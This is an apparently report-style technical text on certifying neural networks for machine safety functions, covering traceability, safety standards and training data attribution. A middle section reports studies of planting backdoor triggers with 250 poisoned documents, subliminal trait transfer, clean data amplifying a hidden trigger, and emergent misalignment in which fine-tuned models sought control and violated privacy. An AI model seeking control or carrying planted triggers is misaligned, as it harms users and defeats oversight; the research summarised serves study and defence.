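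A trained network is modular only in form. A developer can draw its layers as a block diagram, but in ordinary software each module also has its own job, which a tester can check separately. TR 5469 points out that designers of safety software usually keep countermeasures for different hazards from interfering with one another. If the developers discover the problem with wheelchairs and add 2,000 pictures of them, the next training run may change all 3 million parameters and make the network better at detecting wheelchairs but worse at detecting crouching people. Researchers can estimate how much a training picture contributed to an output, but that does not isolate the countermeasure so that someone can test it separately.

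Developers can restore some separation by using several networks. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) recommends dividing machine learning components into smaller ones with smaller tasks. If a second network detected only wheelchairs and could also stop the robot, the developers could retrain it without changing the first. The robot would probably stop needlessly more often, since each network adds its own false alarms.

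Code review works well on the program around the network. For example, a careful reviewer might notice that if a calculation goes wrong, the score can be "not a number", a special value for undefined results. In C, the comparison `score >= 0.1f` is then false, so the robot keeps moving. The programmer can fix this by writing `!(score < 0.1f)` instead.

The same colleague could do little with the parameters. In the scanner program, he or she found a limit of 200 where the requirement was 2,000. Suppose the script that labels the pictures had a similar mistake and marked people as too close only within 200 mm. A reviewer could find the mistake in the script, because it is ordinary code. After training, though, the limit isn't written anywhere in the network, and a reviewer who opened the parameter file would see 3 million plausible numbers. Reviewers therefore have to check the scripts and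 labels before training, and that check can't find anything that goes wrong during training.

Structural test coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run. In ordinary software, a line that no test has reached may contain an undiscovered mistake. A neural network's layer code runs the same multiplications and additions for every picture. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage. If the person detector were tested only on a picture of an empty floor, the test report would show full coverage although no test had included a person.

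TR 5469 gives a more general reason. Testers of ordinary software can start from the structure of the problem or the structure of the program, because the two roughly correspond. In the scanner program, the 2,000 mm limit was both a boundary in the requirement and a comparison in the code, so two tests, one on either side, were enough to check it. A trained network's structure doesn't correspond to the problem's in this way, and testers don't know where its boundaries are.

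The last measure is impact analysis, which determines what a change affects. When a heavier gripper raised the limit from 2.0 to 2.2 m, the programmer of the scanner version changed one number. With the camera, the developers have to relabel every picture of a person between 2.0 and 2.2 m away and retrain the network. An impact analysis would then find that the change affects the whole network. Even if overall accuracy stays the same, with both versions missing 100 of 10,000 test pictures, the new version may miss 100 people whom the old one detected.

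Part of this problem could be avoided by having the network estimate the person's distance and ordinary code compare it with the limit. The heavier gripper would then again require a change to one number. This design wouldn't help if the factory replaced the camera or issued darker work clothes. Changing the computer matters too. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, requires an impact analysis when the hardware or software that runs a network changes, because the network may not behave exactly as before.

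### How much of IEC 61508-3 applies?

Developers of embedded software for PL e still cannot rely on ISO 13849-1 alone, as Bohlscheid (2025) shows in slides on the current edition. Annex A of TR 5469 lists the techniques in IEC 61508-3 in nineteen tables, with comments on how each applies to AI. The most common comment is "Applicable to AI technology elements as well."

A note limits the annex to Class I, the report's term for AI that developers can build to existing safety standards, so the annex does not show that most of the standard covers the person detector. Annex B describes a warehouse robot whose protective stop depends on a neural network, and puts that network in Class II, where existing standards are not enough by themselves.

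The annex often treats the general code and the model differently. Coding standards and static analysis (checking code without running it) apply to software libraries but are difficult or very difficult to apply to models. Formal proof is possible for portions of an application but hardly possible for a whole one. The annex suggests measuring module size by the number of nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code.

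The annex accepts traceability between safety requirements and software design, but the main text warns that even a simplified network has too many parameters for anyone to understand how each contributes to meeting a requirement. Both can be true if "design" means the arrangement of the layers, but then the traceability doesn't extend to the parameters that determine when the robot stops. The annex also calls stateless design "not appropriate" for AI, although a network that scores each picture separately keeps no memory of earlier ones.

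*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* cites an older assessment that gives a similar impression, with about 40% of software safety methods not applying to machine learning models. The remaining 60% is less reassuring than it sounds, because a naming convention counts as much as a code review, and in the person detector the methods that fail are the ones that should show whether the robot stops for people.

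*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) raises the more basic objection that the tables in IEC 61508 assign techniques to each safety integrity level without considering AI, so completing them is insufficient for an AI component. The standards also have no metrics for how effective their measures are, so it is hard to say how much other evidence would compensate for a missing code review.

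### The same gap in aircraft software

Aviation engineers ran into the same problem with DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, which also requires traceability in both directions between requirements and code. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, use the example of a system that recognises runways. Nobody can write down every way a runway may look in different weather and light, so developers use millions of pictures instead. The trained program is a long arithmetic expression that nobody can trace to a functional requirement. Engineers therefore can't use traceability to show that the program is complete, and they can't rule out unintended behaviour.

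SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a planned aviation standard for machine learning, describes this as an industry consensus. It says the low-level design that the machine develops is "not directly traceable to functional needs". Some of the same engineers worked on several of these documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. For example, Christophe Gabreau of Airbus contributed to both the runway paper and the white paper by Delseny and colleagues. However, the finding doesn't depend on this agreement, because anyone can check it against the training formula.

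Aviation regulators have responded by starting with less critical functions. Aircraft software has assurance levels from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not initially accept machine learning at levels A or B, and that the planned standard covers only C and D. The page of the European group working on the standard, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report, says it is still uncertain how to certify such applications confidently.

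### Randomness, opacity and missing specifications

The common complaint that neural networks in safety functions are random is mostly wrong. Critics also often say that nobody can understand these networks, or that nobody has specified what they should do. The three complaints have different remedies.

The factory installs a single trained network with fixed parameters. That network is an arithmetical formula, so the same picture gives the same score, although EUROCAE writes that AI systems have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". Delseny and colleagues call learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic", which is true of training. The starting parameters and the order of the pictures are usually random, so two training runs produce different networks.

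Small variations can remain because computers round their results. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer adds the 1 first and to 1 if it cancels the large numbers first. A processor that performs many additions at once may change their order from one run to the next. Developers can prevent this by fixing the order.

A network's outputs can be repeatable and still be unpredictable. TR 5469 observes that the outputs of AI systems can seem probabilistic even when the algorithm is deterministic. Anyone who reads the scanner program knows what it will do at 1,217 mm, but the only practical way to learn the network's score for a new picture is to run it. TR 5469 also describes deliberate changes to a picture that are too small for people to notice but greatly change the output. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the outputs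 "neither random nor unpredictable" and expect consistent responses to similar inputs.

A network may miss someone because they are crouching in a shadow, and it will then probably miss them in the next picture too. This is a systematic failure, and a second channel with an identical network would share it. Random failures would be safer in this respect because they would rarely repeat. If the network missed a person in one picture out of a hundred, purely by chance, it would miss the same person in three pictures in a row only one time in a million.

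*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) correctly notes that no low-level design leads from a network's requirements to its parameters. But it mistakenly attributes this to a lack of determinism, claiming that traceability in DO-178C assumes the same input always produces the same output. The person detector can meet that condition, and its table still has the same gaps. A program that waits for a random time before resending a lost message doesn't meet it, yet is easy to specify, review and trace.

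Opacity and a missing specification can also occur separately. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small network by Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function for which the US regulator has approved a means of compliance. The network replaces an ordinary algorithm that needs more computing power. Engineers can presumably use the old algorithm to calculate the right altitude for any flight, so the network has a nearly complete specification, but its parameters are no easier to read than those of other networks.

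The person detector has both problems. If researchers could translate its parameters into readable rules, an assessor would know what the network treats as a person but would still have no written definition to compare with those rules.

### Can anyone specify what a person looks like?

The missing definition is part of what safety engineers call the semantic gap. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, define the gap as the lack of a specification for a concrete relationship between inputs and outputs. They argue that it undermines the traceability the V-model depends on. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* uses the term for the difference between what people implicitly want from a component and the explicit requirements developers work with. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses it for the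 difference between a system's implied functions and its actual ones. A better specification would not necessarily close all three gaps, because the third concerns what developers build rather than what they write down.

Defenders of neural networks can object that the gap has little to do with networks, since a programmer who wrote a person detector by hand would also need a definition of a person. *Safe AI* (2022) likewise treats the problem as independent of the AI technique, and notes that developers often choose machine learning because the inputs are complex, incomplete and noisy. No technology could satisfy an assessor who demanded a complete specification of human appearance.

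Existing safety sensors avoid the problem by measuring something simpler. TR 5469 raises the question of how a specification could cover every kind of pedestrian, including a person in a wheelchair, and refers to two standards for protective sensors, IEC 61496 and IEC TS 62998-1. These break person detection down into functions that developers can trace, such as requiring a certain number of pixels or measurements to return a value within a stated tolerance. A laser scanner needs no definition of a person if it responds to every object above a certain size, although this means the robot also stops for pallets. The designer still has to assume that people are large enough and reflect enough light to be detected, but can write these assumptions down and test them.

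The objection is therefore right about programs that have to tell people from pallets, but it is less convincing about traceability. If a programmer wrote a rule that counted any moving shape taller than 1.2 m as a person, a reviewer could see at once that the robot would not stop for someone crouching. A network might detect far more people, but no reviewer could tell from its parameters whom it would miss. An assessor who approved the handwritten rule because its records were complete would be approving the more dangerous robot. At PL d, it would be sensible to reject the rule because of the flaw the review revealed, and to ask for other evidence about the network.

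More detailed requirements would help with both. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says that safety requirements are scattered across regulations, incident reports and unstated expectations. It proposes using foundation models to draft requirements, which people and consistency checks would confirm or reject. Such a model might well have suggested wheelchairs before anyone collected the pictures. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* warns about the limits of handling cases one at a time. Developers of automated vehicles add special functions for known problems, such as recognising sirens, which makes the systems more complex, yet new rare cases keep appearing.

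The warehouse robot in TR 5469 is an attempt to give a network a task that engineers can specify. The network turns camera pictures into a depth image, which records how far away each point is. Ordinary software converts the image into a three-dimensional view and stops the robot if something is in the wrong place. Engineers don't have to define what counts as a person, and they can check the network's distances with a measuring instrument. Like the laser scanner, this system would also stop the robot for pallets. SW-1 could be written as a distance with a tolerance, but engineers still couldn't trace that requirement to the network's parameters.

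## Can a network's behaviour be traced back to its training data?

The person detector's traceability table does not link SW-1, the requirement to stop when a person is closer than 2.0 m, to the network's 3 million parameters. But the parameters came from 100,000 labelled pictures, which people can inspect. If researchers could show which pictures make the robot stop for someone crouching, an assessor might trace the requirement to those pictures, and from them to the robot's behaviour, without understanding the parameters.

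Training data attribution methods are used to trace a network's behaviour back to its training pictures. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes an attribution method as taking one prediction and giving every training example a score for its contribution. For the person detector, this would mean computing 100,000 scores for each picture an assessor asks about.

### Leave-one-out retraining and influence functions

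The most direct way to find out what an example contributed is to train the network again without it. Write D for the training data, θ(D) for the parameters that training produces from them, and m for some measurement, such as the loss on a test picture of a crouching person. The influence of example z is then

m(θ(D)) − m(θ(D without z)).

Leave-one-out retraining needs a new training run for every example. If the person detector takes an hour to train, retraining it once for each picture would take more than eleven years.

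Influence functions are a shortcut from statistics. Instead of removing an example, the researcher works out how the best parameters would move if the example counted slightly less, and then extends that movement in a straight line to full removal. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, derive the result. Removing z from N examples changes the parameters by about

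(1/N) × H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z),

and therefore changes the loss on a test picture q by about

(1/N) × ∇ℓ(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

The gradient ∇ℓ(z) lists how the loss on z responds to a small change in each parameter. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves around the trained parameters. Where the curve is steep, moving the parameters would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, so H⁻¹ makes the predicted movement small. A positive result means that the loss on q would rise without z, so z helped the network on q.

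### A network with one parameter

A straight line through the origin, y = wx, shows how good the shortcut is. Fitting it to the points (1,1), (2,2) and (3,6) by least squares gives

w = Σxy / Σx² = 23/14 = 1.64.

Without the third point, the answer is 5/5, or exactly 1.00.

For the influence estimate, let the loss on each point be half the squared error. At w = 1.64 the line passes 1.07 below the third point, so the gradient of that point's loss is 3 × (−1.07) = −3.21. The Hessian of the average loss is 14/3. The estimated change in w is (1/3) × (3/14) × (−3.21) = −0.23, which gives w = 1.41. The estimated change has the right sign but is only about a third of the true change.

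| Point removed | w after refitting | w by influence estimate | Share of the true change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1,1) | 1.69 | 1.69 | 93% |
| (2,2) | 1.90 | 1.83 | 71% |
| (3,6) | 1.00 | 1.41 | 36% |

The estimates rank the three points correctly, so the method would score perfectly on a test that measured only ranking. The estimated size is least accurate for the third point, which matters most. That point contributes 9 of the 14 units in Σx², but the formula still uses 14 after the point is removed, when only 5 remain. Here the error is easy to correct, because multiplying the estimate of −0.23 by 14/5 gives the exact change, −0.64.

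A point's influence also depends on the other points in the data. Removing (2,2) raises w by 0.26 when the third point is present. Without the third point, the remaining two both give w = 1, so removing (2,2) changes nothing.

### Why the error is harder to bound in a deep network

The repair works because the loss of a straight line is a parabola, with the same curvature everywhere and a single lowest point that least squares finds exactly. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that the usual derivation of influence functions assumes a single minimum and a training program that reaches it. Deep networks generally meet neither condition. The curvature of their loss changes as the parameters move, so the only sure way to measure the error in the straight-line estimate is to do the retraining that the estimate was meant to avoid.

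The formula may not estimate the effect of leave-one-out retraining. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes a finding by Bae and colleagues that influence calculations on real networks can instead track roughly how the network would respond if it had to stay close to its present parameters and outputs.

The Hessian is also too large to invert directly in practice. It has 9 trillion entries for a network with 3 million parameters. Two widely used methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, approximate it. TRAK compresses the gradients with random projections, and EK-FAC treats the network layer by layer.

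Other methods follow the training run step by step instead of looking only at its end. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that the largest correctable error in these methods came from assuming plain gradient descent, when most developers train with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. They corrected this and compared the estimates with retraining runs that left one example out of one training step. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, improved in all four settings but still ranged from 0.09 to 0.84. For one small image network, it fell from 0.79 to 0.09 when they raised the learning rate a hundredfold.

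They also derived a formula that predicts, without retraining, which examples have the largest errors. Its predictions correlated with the true errors at between 0.83 and 0.89. The formula helps a researcher decide which scores to distrust, but it doesn't give an upper limit on any score's error.

### How well do the estimates match retraining?

The usual test is the linear datamodelling score (LDS), which *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes. Researchers predict the effect of removing a random group of training examples by adding up the examples' attribution scores. They then retrain the network without the group, measure the actual effect, and repeat this for many groups. The LDS is the correlation between the predicted and measured effects.

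Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, differentiated through every step of training to compute the exact first-order influence of the training data, and came close to a perfect linear datamodeling score (LDS). For an image classifier, they report an LDS of 0.96, against 0.25 for the best older method. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned with instructions, the LDS was 0.97, and the older methods did no better than guessing.

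These figures apply to removing a random 1% of the data, and agreement declines as the share removed grows towards 20%. The method also needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard procedures don't. Ilyas and Engstrom fix every random choice, so the method predicts how one particular network would have turned out. This suits certification rather well, because a factory installs a single network.

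MAGIC takes three to five times as long to explain one prediction as the network takes to train. If training takes an hour, explaining the person detector's results on 10,000 test pictures would take at least 30,000 hours. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by measuring mixtures of many predictions in one pass and working out the individual influences from a limited number of these mixtures. Their methods outperform the available alternatives given the same amount of computation, but they only approximate the influences that MAGIC calculates exactly.

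Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, found a more serious limit when they applied MAGIC to language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. The models had 86 and 152 million parameters and trained on equal parts web text and synthetic sums. In the smaller model, a running quantity in the calculation grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.5% multiplies a number by about 10⁶⁶, far above the common 32-bit format's maximum of about 10³⁸. Nearly 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. When the researchers capped the growth, every score was finite, but the LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22, which they could not distinguish from chance.

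Attribution could be much more accurate over short stretches of training. Over four windows of 100 steps in the larger model, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. In one test on the smaller model, the LDS was −0.08 over a window of 400 steps, although the batch size changed too. Attribution can therefore be very accurate about what a network learned in the last hundred steps but nearly useless about its training as a whole, which is what an assessor needs to know about.

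Another way to test an attribution method is to see whether it finds documents known to be responsible for an output. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents could have taught it each one. When a single document contained the fact, TRAK found it about 90% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents contained it, TRAK's top 50 results included fewer than 10% of them. The share found by EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. A keyword search did well throughout because the invented names were easy to match.

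The usual loss is part of the cause. Its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer, so text the model has learned thoroughly produces very little gradient. Yu and colleagues improved recall by 35 to 72 percentage points by switching to a different loss and counting only the highest-scoring words. The person detector's loss contains the same factor, so a picture of a person that the network correctly scores at 0.99 would have a factor of 0.01 and would seem to have contributed almost nothing. Thousands of similar pictures of people walking would also be much like the 50 documents, and there is no keyword search for pictures.

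### Small changes in the data with distant effects

Several recent experiments, most of them with language models, show that people can badly misjudge what a network will learn from its training data. This makes poor attribution a more serious problem, because a reviewer can't rely on reading the examples to predict their effects.

The first involves fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a small set of examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes how fine-tuning on a narrow task can cause harmful behaviour far outside that task, an effect called emergent misalignment. Models trained to write insecure program code tended to seek control and violate privacy in other conversations, while models trained on incorrect advice made directly harmful recommendations. Researchers still disagree about why. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff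 and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model may behave badly on some questions and normally on others. Harmless training examples can also have broad effects. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 obsolete American bird names, it took on the manner of a 19th-century speaker on other subjects too.

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training examples that have no visible connection with it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the original design by Cloud and colleagues, who told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on this output sometimes showed a preference for cats too, even though a reviewer could read all the numbers and find nothing wrong.

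As its title suggests, that paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. The effect does seem to depend on the student's training procedure. In experiments described below, Clarke and colleagues also saw it when they trained all the parameters, but in most of those runs it had disappeared by the end. With LoRA and a simpler optimiser, one of their models never showed it. Whichever explanation is right, this complicates attribution, because the same data produced the trait under one procedure and not under another.

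A few hundred bad examples can be enough to change a network's behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest models read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

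A spot check would be unlikely to find the 250 planted documents. If the clean documents were about as long as the planted ones, the largest data set would contain some 155 million documents. A reviewer who read 10,000 documents chosen at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing at least one planted document.

### When clean data make a fault worse

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding good data brought out the effect of bad data instead of diluting it. In one, a teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 number sequences, all in response to requests that mentioned a user called Michael. A student model trained on these sequences alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 harmless sequences, which the same teacher had written for other users without the instruction. The student trained on both sets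 answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. More training on the 5,000 sequences alone did not have this effect.

The explanation that Clarke and colleagues propose resembles the three-point example, where the influence of (2,2) depended on (3,6). In the 5,000 sequences, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the student can't tell which of them goes with German. The clean sequences have the task without the German, which leaves the name. In their simplified regression model, the student shows a fraction

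L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

of the teacher's trait, where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and q, from 0 to 1, is how closely their tasks match. The constants a and c reflect how strongly training resists connecting the trait with the task and with the name. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples gives 76%, and adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

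The formula reproduces the general pattern, but the researchers treat it only as a hypothesis. It doesn't explain why enough poisoned examples can sometimes teach the trait without any clean data, or why the choice of optimiser matters.

The same pattern appeared with bird names. Adding current names to the obsolete ones raised the share of 19th-century answers from 8.1% to 71.9% in one model. It also appeared in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, which is more relevant to a camera. Some pictures of the digits 0 to 4 had a white patch in one corner and were wrongly labelled 7. After training on 500 of these, along with correctly labelled pictures of other digits, the network misread 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched pictures of 0 to 4 raised that rate to 60.5%, while adding the same number of correct pictures of 5, 6, 8 and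 9 instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%. All the added pictures were correct, so nobody could have told which set would increase the errors by inspecting them one at a time.

### What carries over to robots

Of these experiments, only the one with the digit classifier involves images, and that classifier is far simpler than a person detector. None of the experiments involves a robot. A vision-language-action model usually contains a language model, so it could plausibly inherit emergent misalignment or subliminal traits, but that is an inference. Any figure for the number of bad pictures that would spoil a person detector is also an inference, and there is no reason to expect it to be 250.

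The inference is most convincing where the explanation doesn't depend on language. Suppose one of the factory's cameras has a scratched lens, and someone mislabels 500 of its pictures as showing nobody within 2.0 m. By analogy with the digits, adding thousands of correct pictures from the other cameras might make the detector more dangerous, by teaching the network that a scratch means nobody is near.

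There is some direct evidence from robot control. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of control network to put a green ball in a basket and tested them on a real arm in 1,340 trials. The demonstrations began with a typical pause of 2.8 seconds before the human operator moved. One of the four, Diffusion Policy, learned to stay still, and the arm never started in 106 of 110 trials. After Cowling cut out the pauses, the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150. He tested the two versions mostly on different days, but a network retrained with the pauses and tested alongside the others also froze in 9 of 10 trials.

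A reviewer might easily have accepted those pauses, since every demonstration showed the task done properly. But the pauses alone weren't enough to cause the failure. Two of the other kinds of network were also trained on these recordings, and they started every time. An attribution method that identified the first seconds of each recording as a cause of failure would have been right for Diffusion Policy but wrong for those two.

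Researchers have begun to apply attribution to robots as well. *CUPID* (2025) uses influence functions to estimate how a robot's performance would change without a given demonstration. *RL-IF* (2026) studies simulated walking robots that learn by trial and error. Removing a single record often makes a negligible difference to these robots' final behaviour, which also varies considerably by chance each time they are retrained. The researchers therefore had to remove records in groups of 4,096 to measure a stable effect.

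### How much do two training runs differ?

Two training runs on the same data hardly differ on the usual average measures, such as loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the loss of a 300-million-parameter language model had a standard deviation of about 0.008 across runs that differed only in their starting parameters and the order of the data.

Networks trained on the same data can vary far more in particular behaviours than in accuracy. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao also measured the share of test pictures for which a program could prove that no change below a certain size would alter the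 classifier's answer. This share averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviations were 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for this share.

Cowling's arm shows the same thing in behaviour that a machine builder would notice. Four networks of a type called SmolVLA, trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds, failed to start in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of their ten trials. Ten trials are few, and when Cowling tested the same network twice, the number of successes differed by 2 on average, but chance in the testing is unlikely to explain a spread from 8 to 0. Diffusion Policy, another type, varied even more. After training on 100 demonstrations without the pauses, one seed gave 6 successes in ten trials and another gave none, then none again when Cowling repeated the test. He found no clear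 difference between seeds for the remaining two types, which had the highest success rates. How much the seed matters apparently depends on the type of network, and probably on the behaviour too.

This variation limits what any attribution method can explain. If the data don't determine whether the arm starts, dividing the credit among the demonstrations can't explain why one arm started and another didn't. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore propose asking how an example changes the range of networks that training might produce. In one of their examples, removing one data point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between training runs. A score based on the average would have made that point look unimportant.

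Lee and colleagues tested whether influence scores from one training run hold for another. They ranked the same blocks of training text by influence in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, and the correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Categories of text were more consistent. In all the runs, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were more than twice as common among the most influential blocks, both helpful and harmful, as in the data overall.

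### What an assessor would need

For the person detector, an assessor would want to trace SW-1 to the pictures that make the network meet it, and trace any picture to its effects on the robot. The closest available thing is a list of 100,000 scores for one prediction at a time. Even if every score were exact, the list might show that thousands of pictures each contributed a tiny amount to a crouching person's score of 0.93, whereas the same question about the scanner program led to one line of code.

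The scores would also need an error limit. PL d allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, and a rank correlation of 0.96 cannot be converted into a failure rate. The LDS measures how well a method orders the effects of removing random groups of examples. A safety case would depend on unusual examples, like the third point in the regression, where a method can order the effects correctly but still get their size wrong by a factor of 2.8.

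The assessor would have to start again after a change. The heavier gripper forces the developers to retrain the person detector, and if the detector behaves like the models that Lee and colleagues studied, the assessor could learn almost nothing about the new network from the old scores for individual pictures.

Some failures have no guilty picture at all. TR 5469, in the edition by the Bureau of Indian Standards, warns that a model will be incorrect if its training data leave out important cases. If no picture shows a person in a wheelchair, attribution can only divide responsibility among the pictures that do exist. It may point to pictures of trolleys, which could give an alert engineer the right idea, but the engineer has to think of wheelchairs. (What developers can do about such gaps is a matter of data quality, and finding out what the network has learned from trolleys is a matter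 for interpretability.)

Attribution is more useful as a tool for developers. Reviewers can use it to find pictures with unexpectedly large scores, some of which will have wrong labels. Developers can then test whether a wrong label affected the network's behaviour by correcting it and retraining.

An assessor could also ask for retraining without whole categories of pictures, which needs no influence estimates. When Lee and colleagues removed the worked examples from their arithmetic data, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same number of blocks at random. For the person detector, testing twenty categories with three seeds each would take 60 hours, plus a few more for comparison runs. The result might show that the robot stops for wheelchairs only because of the 50 wheelchair pictures, but the assessor would still have to find out whether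 50 are enough.

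## What changes when the training data are uncurated?

Somebody has to count the wheelchair pictures before an assessor can ask whether 50 are enough. The person detector's developers collected and labelled all 100,000 pictures themselves, so they can search the labels for wheelchairs, see which cameras took the pictures, and take more. Developers of a robot foundation model instead start mostly with pictures, text and recordings that other people made for other purposes.

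### Data specified from the hazards

TR 5469 ties the data to the hazard analysis. Engineers first set limits on where and how the machine will operate. They then check the data against four questions:

1. Do the data sets contain every dangerous scenario from the hazard analysis?
2. Do the test data cover all reasonable variations of each scenario?
3. Are the test data numerous and diverse enough to cover every state the system could be in after training?
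4. Do the results stay stable across inputs that a person would put in the same group?

To check the scenarios, developers list the attributes that mark each risk, such as "wheelchair" or "crouching", and look for matching pictures. They also look for accidental patterns. If all 50 wheelchair pictures come from the day shift, the network may miss wheelchairs at night. Six postures, five kinds of clothing, four levels of light and three degrees of concealment make 360 combinations. TR 5469 suggests using combinatorial testing, a method from ordinary software, which can cover every pair of values with as few as 30 combinations. Developers can fill gaps with simulated pictures or delete real ones to correct an imbalance.

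Stability depends partly on keeping test pictures separate from training pictures, because a network may have memorised the pictures it trained on. A separate team can do the testing if the risk justifies it. Developers should also check that their data sources are credible and that nobody has tampered with the data.

IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, treats poor data as a potentially significant source of systematic failures. Collecting data is expensive, so developers may be tempted to write the specification around the data they already have. IET advises them to start from the hazards and let the requirements determine what to collect. For the person detector, this would add a useful link to the traceability table, from SW-1 to a list of required pictures, but the table would still lack a link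 from those pictures to the robot's behaviour.

TR 5469 refers developers to the ISO/IEC 5259 series for details on data quality. The car industry's ISO/PAS 8800 describes a cycle in which developers define safety requirements, specify and collect data, choose a network, measure its performance and deal with its weaknesses. They repeat the cycle until they have enough evidence for a safety argument.

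### Fraunhofer's person detector

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, applies this cycle to a task much like the factory's. A robot arm has to stop for people but keep working when a driverless transport vehicle passes. The engineers listed the conditions the system must handle, including light, dust, background, human body measurements and a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. Three ceiling cameras recorded colour and depth pictures, and staff drew boxes around the people and vehicles. Whenever the detectors performed poorly in a situation, the engineers recorded more examples of it.

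They set the requirement at PL b, or fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Their test set had 2,520 frames with 7,532 labelled people, and included hard cases such as people hidden behind boxes. The system missed 1,897 of them, or about 25%. Kurzidem and colleagues calculate that combining nine frames would be enough, because

0.2518⁹ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶.

This figure is the chance of missing one person nine times in a row, but the PL b limit is in failures per hour. The result is within the limit if one person an hour approaches the robot, but sixty approaches an hour would lead to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ failures an hour, 24 times the limit. Waiting for nine frames could also take 0.9 seconds at ten frames a second, and a person walks 1.44 m in that time.

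Kurzidem and colleagues point out that the calculation also assumes the misses are independent. But a worker who kneels to tie a shoe looks much the same in all nine frames, so a miss in one frame makes misses in the others more likely. The dangerous misses they identified involved people partly hidden from the camera, people in unusual poses, and people with an unexpected appearance, such as someone in a fire protection suit.

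The engineers blame the unusual poses on the data behind common detectors, since most data sets show people walking or standing upright. The white paper proposes using such publicly available detectors, so even this carefully specified example relies on pretraining data that its engineers didn't choose. Their own data served mainly to test the detectors, and did so well. The tests revealed the gaps, and the engineers responded with several camera angles and a conventional motion detector. (The motion detector wouldn't help someone lying still on the floor.)

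### What developers publish about their data

According to *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), developers build a vision-language-action model by fine-tuning an already trained vision-language model, such as PaliGemma or Eagle-2, on robot data. A machine builder who then adapts the model to a factory adds a third stage of training, and may have seen the data only for that stage.

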